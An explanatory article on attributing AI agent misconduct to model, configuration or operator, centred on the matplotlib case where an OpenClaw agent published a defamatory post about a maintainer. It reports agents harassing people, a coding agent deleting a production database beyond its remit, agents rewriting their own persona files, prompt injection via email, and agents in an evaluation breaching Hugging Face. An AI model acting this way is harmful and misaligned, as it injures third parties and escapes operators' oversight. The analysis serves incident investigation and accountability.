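# Attributing an AI Agent's Norm Breaches to Its Model, Its Configuration or Its Operator

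## The parts of an agent and what it means to attribute its conduct to one of them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through actions such as sending messages, browsing websites, running code and posting from its own accounts, sometimes while no person is watching. It commits a norm breach when it violates the written or unwritten rules of the community in which it acts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such breach, the matplotlib incident, in which an agent published a post accusing a maintainer of discriminatory gatekeeping after he rejected its code.

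Onlookers usually attribute such conduct to the model, to the way someone set the agent up, or to a person who told it what to do. Attribution is the attempt to find out which of these explanations is right, and more than one can be. The answer affects how to prevent further breaches. Only the company that trained the model (the developer) can retrain it, but the person or organisation that deployed the agent (the operator) can rewrite a prompt or withdraw a permission the same day.

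### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program calls it in a loop and carries out the actions its output specifies. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a model to chat applications such as WhatsApp, Discord and Telegram. It is a good example because its documentation is public and the agent in the matplotlib incident ran on it. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, an OpenClaw agent has its own workspace, files and memory, and keeps running even when no one is talking to it.

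Each run follows the sequence in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*:

1. A message arrives, from a person, a timer or another program.
2. OpenClaw assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the run adds.
3. The model produces a reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or send a message.
4. OpenClaw checks the form of the request, executes it and gives the result back to the model, which may then request another tool.
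5. When the model has finished, OpenClaw delivers the reply and saves the transcript, the record of inputs, outputs and tool calls.

The standing instructions form the system prompt. OpenClaw's *System prompt* explains that the project's developers wrote the prompt's fixed sections. One section urges the model to keep going until a task is done or blocked, and another briefly reminds it not to seek power or bypass oversight. OpenClaw calls this reminder advisory because it guides the model but enforces nothing. Hard limits come from tool permissions, human approval of commands, sandboxing (confining the agent to a closed-off environment) and lists of permitted channels. OpenClaw deliberately lets operators disable these limits.

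OpenClaw adds files from the agent's workspace below its own sections. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, USER.md holds a profile of the user, and MEMORY.md holds a long-term summary of what the agent has kept from earlier sessions. SOUL.md, the persona file, describes the agent's character and manners. An investigator who finds an aggressive line in SOUL.md still has to check that the model received it. By default, OpenClaw cuts off each of these files after 12,000 characters. A helper agent that the main agent starts gets only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, and an add-on can swap in a different persona before the run begins.

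OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It encourages the agent to have opinions, and ends by inviting it to update the file as it learns who it is and asking it to tell the user about any change. A sentence in a SOUL.md file may therefore come from the project, the operator or the agent. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* makes authorship even harder to determine, because it includes a prompt that an operator can paste in to have the agent rewrite its own file, adding strong opinions and removing any rule that sounds corporate. In that case the project wrote the request, the operator approved the change, and the model wrote the sentences that now steer it.

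An agent's schedule can also lead it to act when nobody has written to it for hours. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a timed turn, every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins), in which the model receives a short prompt and can act on it. OpenClaw sends this prompt as a user message, so a "user" message just before an act does not by itself show that a person typed anything. However, markers in the current version's transcripts distinguish heartbeat turns from those triggered in other ways.

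### The candidate causes

Most disputes involve three competing explanations: model disposition, configuration and operator direction. A model disposition is a tendency of the trained model to act in a certain way across many prompts, tools and tasks. The configuration is everything around the model that shapes its conduct: the system prompt, persona file, memory, tools, permissions, schedule and the code that connects them, which engineers call the scaffold. Its autonomy settings determine when the agent runs, what it may do and whether a person must approve its actions. Operator direction is an instruction to commit the particular act, or approval of it beforehand. Setting up an agent and leaving it to run does not count as operator direction.

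Observers often forget that an agent's context also includes text from its surroundings, such as the web pages, emails and comments it reads. An outsider can hide commands in this text, a technique called prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract private data without any action by the user. Text that isn't malicious can also influence the agent, such as a curt rejection of its work.

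The framework's developers are the other neglected party. Their defaults belong to the configuration, but the operator may never have read them, and they change, so an operator's statement that he left the defaults alone means little without a version number. A copy of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) from 9 January has a default prompt that includes the words "Consider outstanding tasks". Another version of the page, undated and apparently later, has a prompt that directs the model to follow a checklist file strictly and not to revive old tasks. In that version, if the file was missing, the heartbeat still ran and the model decided what to do. The current default is narrower, and the operator has to switch on proactive behaviour. The persona file has changed as well. An apparently older copy of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* has the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally",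 while the newer text tells the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody requested.

### Where these causes sit among incident factors

Ezell and colleagues borrowed from accident investigation, especially in aviation, to sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the deployment or task and cover the task definition, the tools and the information the agent uses. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did, divided into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action.

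| Candidate cause | Example | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Model disposition | A habit of escalating when someone refuses a request | System: training and feedback data, learning methods |
| Configuration | A hostile persona file, an over-broad permission | System for prompt and scaffolding; contextual for tools |
| Operator direction | "Write a post attacking him" | Contextual: task definition, user prompts |
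| Content from the environment | Commands hidden in an email | Contextual: information |
| Framework defaults | A heartbeat prompt the operator never changed | System: system prompt, scaffolding |

The scheme fits the parts of an agent only loosely. A persona file such as SOUL.md is part of the system prompt, but it isn't static if the agent edits it between runs. The scheme also puts an operator's order in the same category as a stranger's injected command, and training in the same category as the system prompt. This isn't a problem for Ezell and colleagues' purpose, because they wanted categories that point to a repair, and they accept that the line between system and context blurs. But it is a problem for attribution, because a finding of "contextual factor" doesn't show whether the operator was responsible.

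The table has no row for cognitive errors because they do not compete with the other causes. Ezell and colleagues treat them as the last step before an incident and as the result of system and contextual factors. Saying that the agent misjudged the situation therefore explains how a breach happened but not why. In EchoLeak, an attacker put an email containing hidden commands in the inbox, Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter it, and the model either mistook the commands for a trusted request or recognised them and complied anyway.

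### Ownership, direction, cause and blame

Public arguments about agents tend to conflate four questions: who owns the agent, whether a person ordered the act, which part would have had to be different for the act not to happen, and who is to blame. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps separate them. A company deploys an agent and instructs it to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work, and escalates until it is harassing people.

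The company owns the agent. Chocron and colleagues use "attribution" only for establishing who owns an agent. Their method searches a model provider's logs for the customer account behind the agent's model calls. "Account tracing" is a clearer name for this, because the result shows who ran the agent but not why it acted.

The company ordered fewer cancellations, not harassment, so it did not direct the harassment, even though a human instruction led to it. Chocron and colleagues draw a related distinction between intentional harm, which the operator deploys the agent to cause, and unintentional harm, which the operator does not seek. The two distinctions don't always match, since someone who writes a vicious persona file and leaves the agent to act on its own may intend harm without ever directing a particular post.

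As for cause, a different objective, a different model or a rule that a person must approve each message might each have prevented the messages. Blame is a further judgement about what people ought to have foreseen and done. Chocron and colleagues state explicitly that calling a harm unintentional does not settle whether the operator is responsible for it.

### What it takes for a part to be a cause

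A part of an agent is a cause of an act if the act would not have happened had that part been different and everything else stayed the same. Several parts can pass this test at once, because most acts depend on several things. Wang and colleagues recount how a coding agent from the company Cursor deleted the production database and backups of another company, PocketOS, in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed it to delete live data. A narrower token would have made the deletion fail. A model that stopped to ask before a destructive command would probably have avoided it, and a compulsory approval step would have given a person the chance to refuse. By this test, the token's broad permissions, the model's failure to ask and the lack of an approval step were all causes of the deletion.

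Causes can also combine within a single part. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI explained that several changes to training had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI could offer this only as a possibility, even with full access to its own system.

The test's result depends on what replaces the part being tested. Replacing a hostile SOUL.md with the default template can give the opposite answer from deleting the file. Models also produce varying output from the same input, so the realistic question is often whether a change would have made the act less likely. The test fails when either of two parts would have been enough to cause the act. If the persona file urges the agent to retaliate against critics and the operator also orders an attack, removing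 either one may leave the attack in place, and testing one part at a time then wrongly rules out both as causes. Experimenters deal with this by varying several parts together.

Someone can pass the test without being at fault. If the matplotlib maintainer had accepted the code, there would presumably have been no post about his rejection. His refusal was therefore a cause of the post, but hardly anyone would call it a fault.

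Wang and colleagues make the strongest case for looking at configuration. They collected 695 incidents from two public databases, sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, and found every kind both where a person took part in each step and where the agent worked largely alone. From this they argue that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations, and that whoever configured the deployment is partly responsible for a failure. The incidents show that the configuration governed what people could notice, stop or undo. They are weaker evidence about what a different model would have done, because Wang and colleagues compared separate incidents involving different products and tasks, and did not run one model under two configurations. Wang and colleagues also note that incident reports rarely record approval requirements or background execution consistently,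 so the configuration details needed to attribute a failure are often missing.

### Who can see what

Attribution is difficult in large part because no outsider sees every step from instruction to action. The division below draws on the system model of Chocron and colleagues and adds the framework's published files.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person or community | The agent's acts, the accounts it used, traffic on their own systems | Prompts, persona file, model calls, the customer account behind them |
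| Operator | Configuration, messages to the agent, saved transcripts | How the developer trained the model |
| Company hosting the model | Text in and out of each model call, time, session, customer account | The agent's acts outside, its tools in operation, any processing before the call |
| Anyone | Published framework defaults | Which version the operator ran and what the operator changed |

The host is often the developer, but some companies serve open models that others trained. When an operator runs a model on his own machines, no outside host has a record of its use.

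The host, where there is one, receives some of the agent's configuration along with the conversation. OpenClaw, for example, puts its persona file, SOUL.md, into the context of an ordinary run. But the host cannot tell from the text whether the operator, the project or the agent wrote a given line. It also cannot readily match a log entry to an actual event. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately investigated anomalies in its own evaluation. Chocron and colleagues report that the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

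That leaves only the operator able to see both the instructions and the acts. He also has the most to lose if the records show that he gave the order, and outsiders usually depend on him to release those records.

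## Case report: the matplotlib agent and its anonymous operator

The agent in the matplotlib incident called itself MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. Its target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Most of the public evidence comes from *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which Shambaugh posted on his blog, The Shamblog, on 12 February 2026, and from its three sequels, *More Things Have Happened*, *Forensics and More Fallout* and *The Operator Came Forward*. Shambaugh was both the injured party and the main investigator, but he published the activity data he relied on, printed the agent's persona file in full and listed the evidence against his preferred explanation.

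### From the pull request to the apology

Matplotlib's maintainers accept new code only if a person takes part and can show that they understand it. They adopted this policy to cope with a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. On the evening of 10 February or soon afterwards, the agent MJ Rathbun opened pull request 31132, a proposal to merge a small speed improvement into the library. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it answered an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written up that issue and run the benchmarks himself to give new programmers an easy first task, although this took him longer than making the change would have. He closed the agent's request. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-specific to merge from anyone.

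On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", on its own blog. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions, found similar speed improvements and presented them as proof of hypocrisy. It claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting a "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked the post in a comment on the closed request and told him to judge the code and not the coder. In a further post, "Two Hours of War: Fighting Open Source Gatekeeping", it listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

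The agent apologized within the same three days. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* quotes part of the apology, in which the agent promised to read project policies before contributing and to focus its responses on the work rather than the people. The agent continued to submit code to other projects.

Shambaugh asked whoever was running the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. In his third post, he set a test to screen out false claimants. Anyone claiming to be the operator had to send him a unique key in a private message and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A match would prove that the sender controlled the account, but it would not reveal who they were or what they had told the agent.

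### The operator's message

Someone came forward anonymously six days after the attack by posting a message on the agent's blog. Shambaugh does not say whether this person ever posted a key, but the post itself showed that they had access to the blog. He accepted the writer as the operator but called them unverifiable.

The operator described a social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They had installed OpenClaw on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts and given the agent the general task of finding bugs in scientific projects, fixing them and opening pull requests. They had also told it to create and manage its own timed reminders for checking GitHub mentions, finding projects and responding to issues. It was to blog frequently about its work and its dealings on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead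 of messages.

By this account, the operator had set up nearly everything the attack required, but not the attack itself. They denied telling the agent to go after Shambaugh's GitHub profile and denied reading the post before it went out. The message, as Shambaugh printed it, also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, that admits operator direction, but it is almost certainly a slip for "did not". The phrase sits between the two denials, "or how to respond" reads naturally only after a negative, and elsewhere the operator reports telling the agent "respond how you want". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* also presents the message as a denial. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) has the same wording as Shambaugh's post, but it is a copy of that post and so cannot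 confirm what the operator wrote. The wording can be checked against the message on the agent's own blog.

The operator also admitted that when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The agent had been bringing such comments to the operator, who told it to stop. This instruction gave the agent more autonomy but did not order it to attack anyone. It also removed the point at which somebody might have read the post before it was published. It is unclear whether the operator would have blocked the post, since they left the agent running for six days after it appeared and did not explain why.

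The operator recalled correcting the agent only once. When the agent reported the bad reactions to its comment on the matplotlib request, the operator told it to "act more professional".

### The agent's statements about itself

Before the operator came forward, MJ Rathbun commented on the question of responsibility in pull request 63 on its website's repository. It wrote that "MJ" had told it to work out issues with maintainers and not to waste tokens arguing, and that this guidance came after the matplotlib incident. But it identified MJ as crabby-rathbun, its own account. Taken literally, the comment means the agent deployed itself and then gave itself instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight, although he later listed the agent's statements about the timing of the guidance as evidence of autonomy.

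The comment also conflicts with the operator's version. The agent attributes two instructions to its operator, and neither matches the single remark about professionalism. The operator may have sent more messages than they admitted, or the model may have paraphrased the one message loosely or made the others up. Only the transcript could show which of these happened.

An agent's account of its own past is unreliable in any case. MJ Rathbun's persona file includes a reminder that each session starts fresh and that the files are its memory, so its recollection of an instruction from days earlier can be no more accurate than its notes. By then, the agent was also exposed to hostile text. Kim Bruning, a reader commenting under Shambaugh's third post, reported that visitors had filled its repositories with attempted prompt injections.

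In its last post, "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", the agent said of its persona file, "I wrote this," then added, "Or maybe it was written for me."

### The persona file beside OpenClaw's default

The operator published a SOUL.md file that departs from OpenClaw's default in some places and keeps it in others. These are the differences and similarities that matter most for the attack:

| OpenClaw default | MJ Rathbun's file |
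|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." | "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| "have opinions" | "Have strong opinions", with an order to stop hedging |
| "be resourceful before asking" | "Be resourceful", figure it out first, then ask if stuck |
| "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" (older default) | No such line; after two prohibitions, "Everything else is fair game" |
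| Not among the default lines that Shambaugh quotes | "Don't stand down", with an order not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you" |
| Not among the default lines that Shambaugh quotes | "Champion Free Speech" |
| Invitation to update the file and request to tell the user of changes | Both kept |

The entry about not standing down is the most directly connected to what happened. It makes the agent's response depend on whether someone is bullying it, and the attack post presents an ordinary closure as prejudice. The phrase "Fight back" in the later post nearly restates the entry.

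But no line in the file tells the agent to retaliate, research an opponent or name anyone in public. The file's two prohibitions are against being an "asshole" and leaking private information, and another line recommends "charm over cruelty". The attack post broke at least the spirit of these lines, so the file alone cannot explain it. The model also had to interpret a polite refusal as bullying and give the combative lines more weight than the restraining ones.

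Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safety training, and the blogger Theahura, whom he quotes, called it "a very tame configuration". Shambaugh still concluded that the file was "primed for drama". The two judgements are compatible, because every line can be mild while together they push the agent in one direction. Reading the file cannot show whether the agent would have attacked him with the default in place, though rerunning the agent can help answer that.

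Before the file came out, Shambaugh had described how an attack might arise from little more than the default. He suggested that an agent with the identity of a scientific coding specialist might treat a rejection as an attack on that identity and see an indignant post as a resourceful, opinionated reply. The real file was more combative than the one he had imagined, which makes an unprompted attack easier to believe and shifts some of the explanation from the model to the configuration.

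### Shambaugh's odds and what they cover

After the operator's message, Shambaugh assigned odds to three explanations.

| Explanation | What it means | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The agent wrote and published the post without instruction, review or approval | 75% |
| Operator direction | The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| Human impostor | There was no agent; a person wrote the post or prompted it in a chat session | 5% |

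He divided autonomous operation into two versions. In 1-A, the operator wrote the persona file more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. In 1-B, the agent edited the file over time until it became combative. He gave no separate odds for the two versions and thought the truth was somewhere between them.

The 75% is the probability that nobody ordered or approved this particular post, not the probability that the model was at fault. It includes the case in which the operator wrote every aggressive line of the persona file. Shambaugh also changed how he classified such files. In his second post, he counted a persona file that tells the agent to retaliate as a human cause, like direct prompting, but in his fourth he counted a combative file as part of autonomous operation. A reader who kept the earlier classification could accept all his evidence and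 still arrive at a much lower figure.

### What each piece of evidence separates

Shambaugh's best-known finding concerns the agent's hours. Robert Lehmann, a reader, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh used the method to collect a fuller set. The Shamblog reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The stretch lasted 59 hours, and the attack post came 8 hours into it. One person working by hand could hardly have kept this up, so the pattern counts heavily against a human impostor. It barely separates autonomous operation from operator direction, because an operator can message a running agent at any moment without leaving a trace on GitHub. Shambaugh also plotted activity by time of day, hoping for clues to how the agent operated, but much of the activity consisted of replies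 and the result seemed to reflect when American users were awake. (A timing study of Moltbook, a social network for agents, looks for human influence in the regularity of posting.)

The speed of the writing is similarly limited as evidence. The agent researched Shambaugh and produced two posts of about a thousand words in quick succession, with obvious factual errors and the dashes, headings and short rhetorical questions typical of model prose. This is good evidence that a model composed the text, and it rules out a person typing the attack unaided. But the speed, errors and style would have been the same if a person had pasted the rejection into a chatbot and asked for an angry reply, or if an operator had sent the agent a one-line instruction.

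The operator's message has spelling mistakes, wanders more than the agent's posts, and uses curly apostrophes where the posts use straight ones. Shambaugh inferred that the operator had typed it in a word processor and copied it across. These differences make it less likely that one person wrote everything, or that the agent wrote its operator's confession. They don't show whether the operator ordered the attack, because the operator's spelling mistakes wouldn't carry over from a short order into the text a model writes.

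The agent already had a blog, earlier posts and a GitHub history, which also counts against someone having invented it for the occasion. Gizmodo noticed a post from before the attack titled "Today's Topic", a template with bracketed blanks for the day's topic, key insight and most interesting finding. It concluded that somebody had directed the agent to churn out hyperbolic posts under tight constraints. The operator's message later confirmed part of this, as they had told the agent to blog often. But an instruction to blog about everything is part of the agent's configuration. It explains why the agent would write a post about a rejected pull request, but doesn't explain why the post attacked a named man.

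The persona file, if genuine, is some evidence that the agent acted autonomously, because an undirected attack is more plausible with this file than with a bland one, whereas a directed attack could have happened with any file. Shambaugh reports that the operator's copy matches the one in the agent's farewell post, apart from several missing lines at the end. This match adds little evidence that the file is genuine, because the operator controlled the machine, the agent and the blog, and could have supplied both copies. It also does not show that the agent was using this text on 11 February.

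Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from the apology. Shambaugh considers it inconsistent with trolling, since a troll would have continued and the agent attacked nobody else. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* treats it as a sign that someone was monitoring the agent. The operator's own account could connect these readings, because the remark about professionalism may have prompted the apology if it came before it. Even so, the operator could have corrected the agent afterward whether or not they had ordered the attack. Shambaugh also argued that no operator seemed to be present because the attack post stayed online after the apology. The operator's admission that the agent had reported the backlash weakens this argument, and *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, a post on the forum of the security company Sysdig, says that the attack post eventually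 came down.

The operator's six-day delay in coming forward is also weak evidence. Shambaugh lists it as a sign that the operator directed the agent, because someone sorry about an accident might have spoken up sooner, but lists coming forward at all as a sign that the agent acted autonomously. A negligent operator facing a large and angry audience had much the same reason to hesitate as a malicious one, and anonymity protects both equally.

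The last item is a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN, which somebody created one or two hours after the story began to spread on Hacker News. If the operator were shown to have created it, that would supply a motive for staging the attack. But the timing fits a stranger exploiting the news at least as well, and Shambaugh thinks this is more likely. He also points out that there was little reason to expect the post to go viral, which makes a plan to profit from it less plausible.

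### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows why the 59 hours can be powerful evidence on one question and nearly worthless on another. To compare two explanations, one multiplies their starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

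| | Autonomous | Directed | Human impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Probability of 59 hours' continuous activity under this explanation | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Product of the two | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.002 |
| New probability (product divided by the total, 0.382) | 52.4% | 47.1% | 0.5% |

The activity is 50 times as probable with an autonomous agent as with an impostor, so the odds between them go from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. It is only about 1.1 times as probable with an autonomous agent as with a directed one (0.50 versus 0.45), so those odds go from even to 1.1 to 1. The probability of the autonomous explanation rises by twelve percentage points, nearly all of it because the impostor explanation becomes much less likely.

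The same calculation applies to the operator's denial. Suppose an innocent operator who comes forward denies ordering the attack 90% of the time, and a guilty one 70% of the time, since a guilty person who speaks at all will usually lie. The denial then multiplies the odds of autonomous to directed by about 1.3, bringing them to 1.4 to 1, or 59% against 41% after allowing for the half a percent that remains for an impostor. Together, the two pieces of evidence have changed the odds only slightly.

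These ratios don't apply to Shambaugh's 75, 20 and 5, because he had already taken the activity and the denial into account. The example also assumes that an impostor has no agent. If a real agent was running and a person wrote or prompted this one post separately, then uploaded it from the agent's account, we would still expect continuous activity, so it isn't evidence against that explanation. The ratios can be multiplied only if the items of evidence are independent given the explanation. The denial, the description of the setup and the persona file all come from one anonymous person, so if that person decided to lie, all three could be false.

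### Who wrote the combative lines

If nobody ordered the attack, the next question is whether the operator or the agent wrote the persona file. Shambaugh found signs of both. "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelt "1st ammendment" look like a person's typing, while many other lines resemble model prose. The operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed. They reported connecting the agent to Moltbook early on, which would have exposed it to a lot of text from other agents.

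The two disputed lines fit that story imperfectly. The one on free speech contains the misspelling that Shambaugh considers distinctly human. The entry that begins "Don't stand down" is the only one with curly apostrophes in the copy of the file on his blog; the apostrophes in the other entries are straight. Shambaugh had treated curly apostrophes as a sign that the operator's message came from a word processor. By the same reasoning, somebody may have typed this entry in another program and pasted it in, which would favour 1-A for the most combative line in the file. But an agent copying a phrase from a web page could also have carried over the apostrophes, so this is only a hint.

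The file's instruction to tell the user about changes is also inconclusive evidence. If the agent edited the file and followed that instruction, the operator would have been told, and their ignorance of the edits would need explaining. But the model could have ignored the instruction, or the operator, having told the agent not to ask questions, could have ignored the notification. If the GitHub account dates from 31 January, as Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) reports, the agent had been in public for only eleven days. That is a short time for gradual drift, though an agent that wakes on timed reminders can make many edits in eleven days.

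SOUL.md would read the same whether the operator wrote it all on the first day or the agent added the same lines one at a time. Telling these apart requires dated versions, which is why Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version.

Even with every version of the file, an investigator would need the transcript to tell why the agent made an edit. If the agent had added "Don't stand down" through one of its own tools, the operator might have told it to in a chat message or pasted in something like the rewriting prompt from OpenClaw's personality guide. The agent might also have made the edit unasked after reading Moltbook. In a log of file changes, all of these would appear as the agent's edits. The cause matters for prevention because an operator can decide to write a calmer file, whereas preventing unrequested edits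 requires someone to lock the file or review its changes.

### Why the model's share is unknown

The operator said they had switched between several models from several providers so that no one company had a full picture of what the agent was doing. This detail hinders attribution more than any other in the message, because a claim about model disposition has to be about a particular model, and the extracts Shambaugh published do not identify the one that wrote the attack. Readers of his blog offered guesses, including Claude Opus.

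Even if the model were identified, investigators would need to give it the same persona file, memory, tools and rejection many times, measure how often it attacked, and repeat the test with other models. Similar rates across all the models would suggest that the configuration was the main cause, while attacks by only one would suggest that its training was. Investigators can't make this comparison with a single event and an unidentified model.

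Rotating between models also makes it harder to separate the model's influence from the configuration's, because an agent's files survive a change of model. One model could have written an aggressive sentence into SOUL.md, and another, which would never have written it, could have acted on it a few days later. The first model's tendency would then have contributed to the attack through the file, and testing only the model that wrote the post would miss it.

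Shambaugh's one argument about models was that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post through their websites, whereas this agent did not refuse. That comparison doesn't isolate the model, because the settings also differ. On a website the user types an explicit request under the developer's own system prompt, while MJ Rathbun had a persona file, a habit of blogging and a fresh rejection to write about. A commenter under the same post added that a request for an emotional response arguing against discrimination might produce a hit piece without triggering a refusal. The same model could therefore refuse in one setting and comply in the other.

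### The case for withholding judgement

Shambaugh thought from the start that "more than likely" no human had told the agent to attack him, but he never claimed to have proof. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that he could not prove it either way. He also thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the public.

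Willison thought the conduct looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but he noted that it is trivial to prompt an agent to do it while keeping full control. If both routes leave the same public trail, nobody can tell whether the agent acted autonomously without seeing the prompts. The operator's message did not remove this objection, because it described the prompts and quoted only a few of them, and it came from the person with the strongest interest in how they looked. The Sysdig forum post even expressed doubt that the message came from the real operator.

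Other sceptics give reasons to suspect human involvement. A reader called Évelyne, commenting under Shambaugh's fourth post, argued that the attack was too sharp a break from the tone and concerns of the agent's earlier writing. She suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and used the character as cover for retaliation. Somebody could test her argument about tone against the agent's earlier posts. But the rejection itself could also explain the change, because it was new and an agent's output can change sharply when its input does.

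Most later accounts rely on Shambaugh's evidence. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1373 and describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the post. *No One to Blame* (August 2026), which applies 20 diagnostic questions about accountability to OpenClaw, calls the episode an autonomous attack but takes its facts from Shambaugh's report, so it does not independently confirm that the agent acted autonomously. Elsewhere, the paper recorded a condition as "not detected" instead of "absent" when its three public sources contained no sign of it. The same caution suits an operator's order in the matplotlib case, because GitHub preserves no trace of one but would not have been where an order was given.

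## Timing and style as signs of human direction

Outsiders who cannot see an operator's instructions can still observe when an agent posts and how it writes. Most attempts to infer human involvement from timing and style concern Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined whether people were behind this behavior and concluded that they mostly were.

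Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments that 55,932 agents posted in the site's first fourteen days. The dataset includes every public post but only about 12% of the comments, mainly from busy threads.

### Measuring how regular an agent is

The method relies on OpenClaw's heartbeat, the timed turn in which an agent wakes and may act. According to Li, Moltbook's instructions had agents check the site every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it at odd moments should disturb the pattern. Li measured the disturbance with the coefficient of variation:

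coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ their mean

Suppose one hypothetical agent posts at intervals of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.08 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. A second hypothetical agent posts at intervals of 0.2, 9, 1 and 6 hours. Its mean is almost the same, at 4.05 hours, but its standard deviation is 4.18 hours, so its coefficient of variation is about 1.03.

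These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of intervals. Because there are so few intervals, dividing by the full number instead lowers the second agent's coefficient to 0.89, which is enough to change its class under Li's thresholds.

Li classified only authors with at least five posts, which left 9,838 and excluded 82% of the agents.

| Coefficient | Li's reading | Authors | Share |
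|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular, autonomous | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular, autonomous | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular, human-influenced | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular, human-influenced | 1,665 | 16.9% |

In total, 15.3% fell below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.0. Li excluded intervals under one second, which are probably duplicate submissions. Li also left out comments, because agents often comment in reaction to something, and that alone would make their timing look irregular. The patterns reportedly held when Li moved the thresholds by 0.1 in each direction.

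### Irregular agents without a human prompt

If events arrive at random at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the gaps between them equals the mean, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1. An agent that posts whenever something in its surroundings catches its attention can therefore reach Li's boundary for human influence with nobody prompting it. If its surroundings have busy and quiet spells, its coefficient will exceed that boundary.

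Excluding comments solves only part of this problem, since an agent can also write a new post in reaction to an event. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) lists other reasons an agent might act off schedule: a mention by another user, a trigger from another program, a retry after hitting a usage limit, a closed laptop, or an owner running out of paid usage. Lewis accepts that regular posting around the clock is good evidence of automation, but holds that irregular posting doesn't prove that a person wrote anything.

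An agent that runs strictly on its heartbeat can still post irregularly, because it can wake and decide not to post. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and posts a fraction p of those times, independently each time. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next has mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at one heartbeat in four scores 0.87, which is in Li's mixed class. To score below 0.5, it must post at more than three heartbeats in four. Among agents that run without human prompting, the measure therefore identifies only those that post nearly every time they wake.

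It is just as easy to mistake regular timing for evidence that no human directed the agent. An operator who writes "attack this person" into the agent's heartbeat checklist has directed the attack, yet the posts will still appear on schedule. Li argues that regular timing is hard to fake because keeping up four-hour intervals over dozens of posts takes sustained effort. That is true for someone typing prompts by hand but not for someone using a timer, and Li acknowledges as a limitation that operators could schedule their prompts.

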